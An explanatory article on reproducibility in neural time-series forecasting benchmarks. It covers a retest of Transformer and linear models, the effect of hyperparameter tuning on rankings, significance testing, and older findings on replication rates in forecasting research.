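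The choice of models to compare also affects which one appears best. According to the preprint, TimeXer would have appeared best by average MSE if iTransformer had been left out. Papers do leave out strong models. For example, the paper that introduced TimeXer did not include TimeMixer as a baseline, although TimeMixer was already available.

#### DLinear on Weather

The preprint uses DLinear on Weather to measure how much tuning can improve a baseline. At the 96-step horizon, DLinear's MSE was 0.198 with the uniform settings that many papers use and 0.168 after tuning, a reduction of 15%. Earlier papers that tuned DLinear reported 0.176, while those that gave every model the same settings reported 0.195 or 0.196. Zeng and colleagues, who introduced DLinear, had warned that it underfits with input windows shorter than 336 steps, but many later papers used 96-step windows.

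An untuned baseline can make a model's improvement look larger than it would in a fair comparison. In the retest, iTransformer's MSE of 0.164 on the same task is 17% below the untuned DLinear's but only 2% below the tuned DLinear's. PatchTST's MSE of 0.146 is 27% below the untuned DLinear's and 13% below the tuned one's.

#### A new model with the best average rank

Brigato and colleagues also built a model, iPatch, to show how easily a new design can appear better than existing ones. It combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST, first relating the channels to one another and then relating successive cycles, such as days, within each channel. Among the six models, iPatch had the best average rank (3.07) and the second-best average MSE and MAE, which many papers would present as a strong result.

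The Friedman test showed no significant difference between the six models (statistic 1.14, p = 0.95). The average ranks of the best and worst models differed by only 0.64, while the critical difference for six models on 14 datasets is about 2.0.

The preprint does report one significant result. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, for which it gives a p-value of 0.05. The exact two-sided sign test gives

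p = 2 · (364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 0.057

where the four numbers are the ways to choose 11, 12, 13 and 14 winning datasets out of 14. This is just above the usual threshold, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. The one-sided value is 0.029, but that test requires a researcher to decide in advance that only a win for iPatch counts.

Three other facts weaken the result. The six models form 15 pairs, so some pair is likely to look unusual by chance. Four of iPatch's 11 wins are on the ETT datasets, and if these count as one dataset, iPatch has 8 wins out of 11 and p rises to 0.23. Some of the wins are tiny, such as an MSE of 0.8489 against 0.8493 on the rainfall data. These facts add to the evidence for the preprint's broader point that no model is clearly ahead.

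#### Advice on which model to use

Repeat studies also contradict one another. Two earlier benchmarks, BasicTS+ and TFB, recommend linear models for data without clear patterns and Transformers for data with clear patterns. Brigato and colleagues tested this at the 96-step horizon on Exchange, which has no clear pattern, and on PedestrianCounts, which has a strong daily cycle. PatchTST, a Transformer, beat the linear DLinear on both. They add that the analysis behind the BasicTS+ recommendation did not include PatchTST.

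On Exchange, however, the result depends on the horizon. At 96 steps, PatchTST's MSE is about 1% lower than DLinear's (0.0953 against 0.0963). At 720 steps, DLinear's MSE is 0.57 and PatchTST's is 1.52, which agrees with the original recommendation. Brigato and colleagues warn that both studies used too few datasets for broad conclusions.

They also tested the advice to use channel-combining models only when the channels are similar. They compared iTransformer, which combines channels, with PatchTST, which does not, on all 14 datasets. Neither model did better as the similarity between channels increased.

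### Tuning budgets in repeat studies

A retest is no more neutral than the papers it checks, since its authors also choose which settings to try. DLinear has no hidden layers or width to choose, so the preprint's search covers only 4 windows and 4 learning rates, or 16 combinations, compared with 384 each for PatchTST and iTransformer. An equal budget of about 50 trials can cover every combination for DLinear but only 13% for each Transformer. This favours the simplest model and may be one reason DLinear kept up with the others.

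TimeMixer had a narrower search than the other networks, with at most three layers and a width of at most 128, because larger versions needed more memory than was available. Brigato and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter, since the settings in the original TimeMixer paper fall within these limits. They did not include the patch length, the number of time steps that PatchTST and TimeXer group into one input, in the search. They set it to one day for data with a daily cycle and chose it by hand for the rest.

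A model's designers also know best how to train it. On the ETT datasets, TimeMixer scored 5% worse in the retest than in its original paper, which could mean that it was poorly trained in the retest or that its original score overstated its accuracy. iTransformer scored 10% better in the retest, probably because its designers had used an input window of only 96 steps.

Brigato and colleagues checked how stable their hyperparameter search was. For four models and ten datasets, they ran two independent searches at the 96-step horizon and trained three networks with each set of chosen settings. The scores mostly agreed, except for PatchTST on BeijingAir and TimeXer on BenzeneConcentration. Both searches covered the same ranges, though, so they could have missed the same better settings.

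They also respond to the objection that their results may not be optimal. They say they want to show how easily small changes in set-up alter the ranking, not to produce a definitive one, so an imperfect search would only support their position. This is a good argument against papers that claim a clear winner from one set of settings. It is weaker as evidence that the models are equally good, because poor tuning adds noise, which hides real differences as well as creating false ones.

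The test also has little power. With 14 datasets, a model needs 12 wins to reach significance in the sign test. A model that was truly better on 70% of all datasets would reach 12 wins in only about 16% of such comparisons. The retest shows that the published claims of a consistent winner do not hold up, but it does not rule out moderate differences between the models.

### Simple methods against complex ones

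Some of the best-known repeat studies found that simple methods beat complicated ones. In 2018 Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared popular machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. The statistical methods were more accurate on both metrics used and at every horizon. A later paper by Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues added deep-learning models. Combinations of the deep-learning models beat most of the statistical and machine-learning methods, especially on monthly series and at long horizons, but took far longer to compute.

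In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions’ winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues write that the M5 competition provided strong evidence that machine-learning methods can outperform statistical ones, contrary to forty years of advice to keep forecasting methods simple. They caution that this was the first such result and might not happen again, and note that every forecasting competition has had a different winner. M5 also differs from M3, which consists of separate, mostly short series. The M5 data contain sales of thousands of related products, from which one model can learn common patterns.

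A similar dispute arose in long-term forecasting in 2023, when Zeng and colleagues questioned whether Transformers are effective for time series forecasting. Their one-layer linear models, including DLinear, beat earlier Transformers such as Informer on nine datasets, often by a large margin. According to Brachet's *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics* (2026), the first Transformers failed against linear models, but more recent ones, such as PatchTST and iTransformer, succeeded.

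The retest by Brigato and colleagues supports a more cautious version of both statements. The newer Transformers have caught up with DLinear and clearly beat it on some datasets, such as Weather and ETTh2. But a tuned DLinear still had the best results on three of the 14 datasets, and it beat each of the other four published models on at least six. Moretti and colleagues describe the field as stuck in a loop, in which each new architecture is presented as the best and soon dismissed in favor of a newer one.

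### No known rate for the whole field

These studies cover a few well-known models or a handful of papers, so they cannot show what share of all published comparisons would hold up. Nobody appears to have counted how many comparisons held up when repeated across a large set of recent neural forecasting papers.

The closest thing to such a count is much older. Evanschitzky and Armstrong (2010), in *Replications of forecasting research*, looked for replications in two leading forecasting journals between 1996 and 2008. Replications made up 8.4% of the empirical papers. Of the replications, 35.3% fully supported the original findings, 45.1% partly supported them and 19.6% did not support them. These percentages match 18, 23 and 10 out of 51.

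Repeating a published comparison most often supports its conclusions only in part. *Replications of forecasting research* describes how Gardner and Diaz-Saiz repeated a 1998 study of forecasting methods with different estimation procedures. They confirmed its main conclusion but disagreed with one of its secondary conclusions. Repeating a modern comparison might similarly show that a new model beats older Transformers but not a tuned linear model.

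Evanschitzky and Armstrong suggest several reasons why replications are rare. Many studies are too unimportant to repeat, authors seldom give enough detail, and reviewers seem to be biased against replications. Researchers who misunderstand significance tests may also think replications are unnecessary. In a 1986 study by Oakes, 42 of 70 academic psychologists believed that a result significant at the 0.01 level had a 99% chance of being significant again. The true chance is usually much lower. If a result has a p-value of 0.05 and the true gap equals the measured one, a repeat with the same sample size will be significant only about half the time.

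The old percentages are not a reliable estimate of the current rate because they predate neural forecasting models and today's shared benchmarks. They also cover only replications that somebody thought worth doing and a journal agreed to publish, and both choices may depend on the result.
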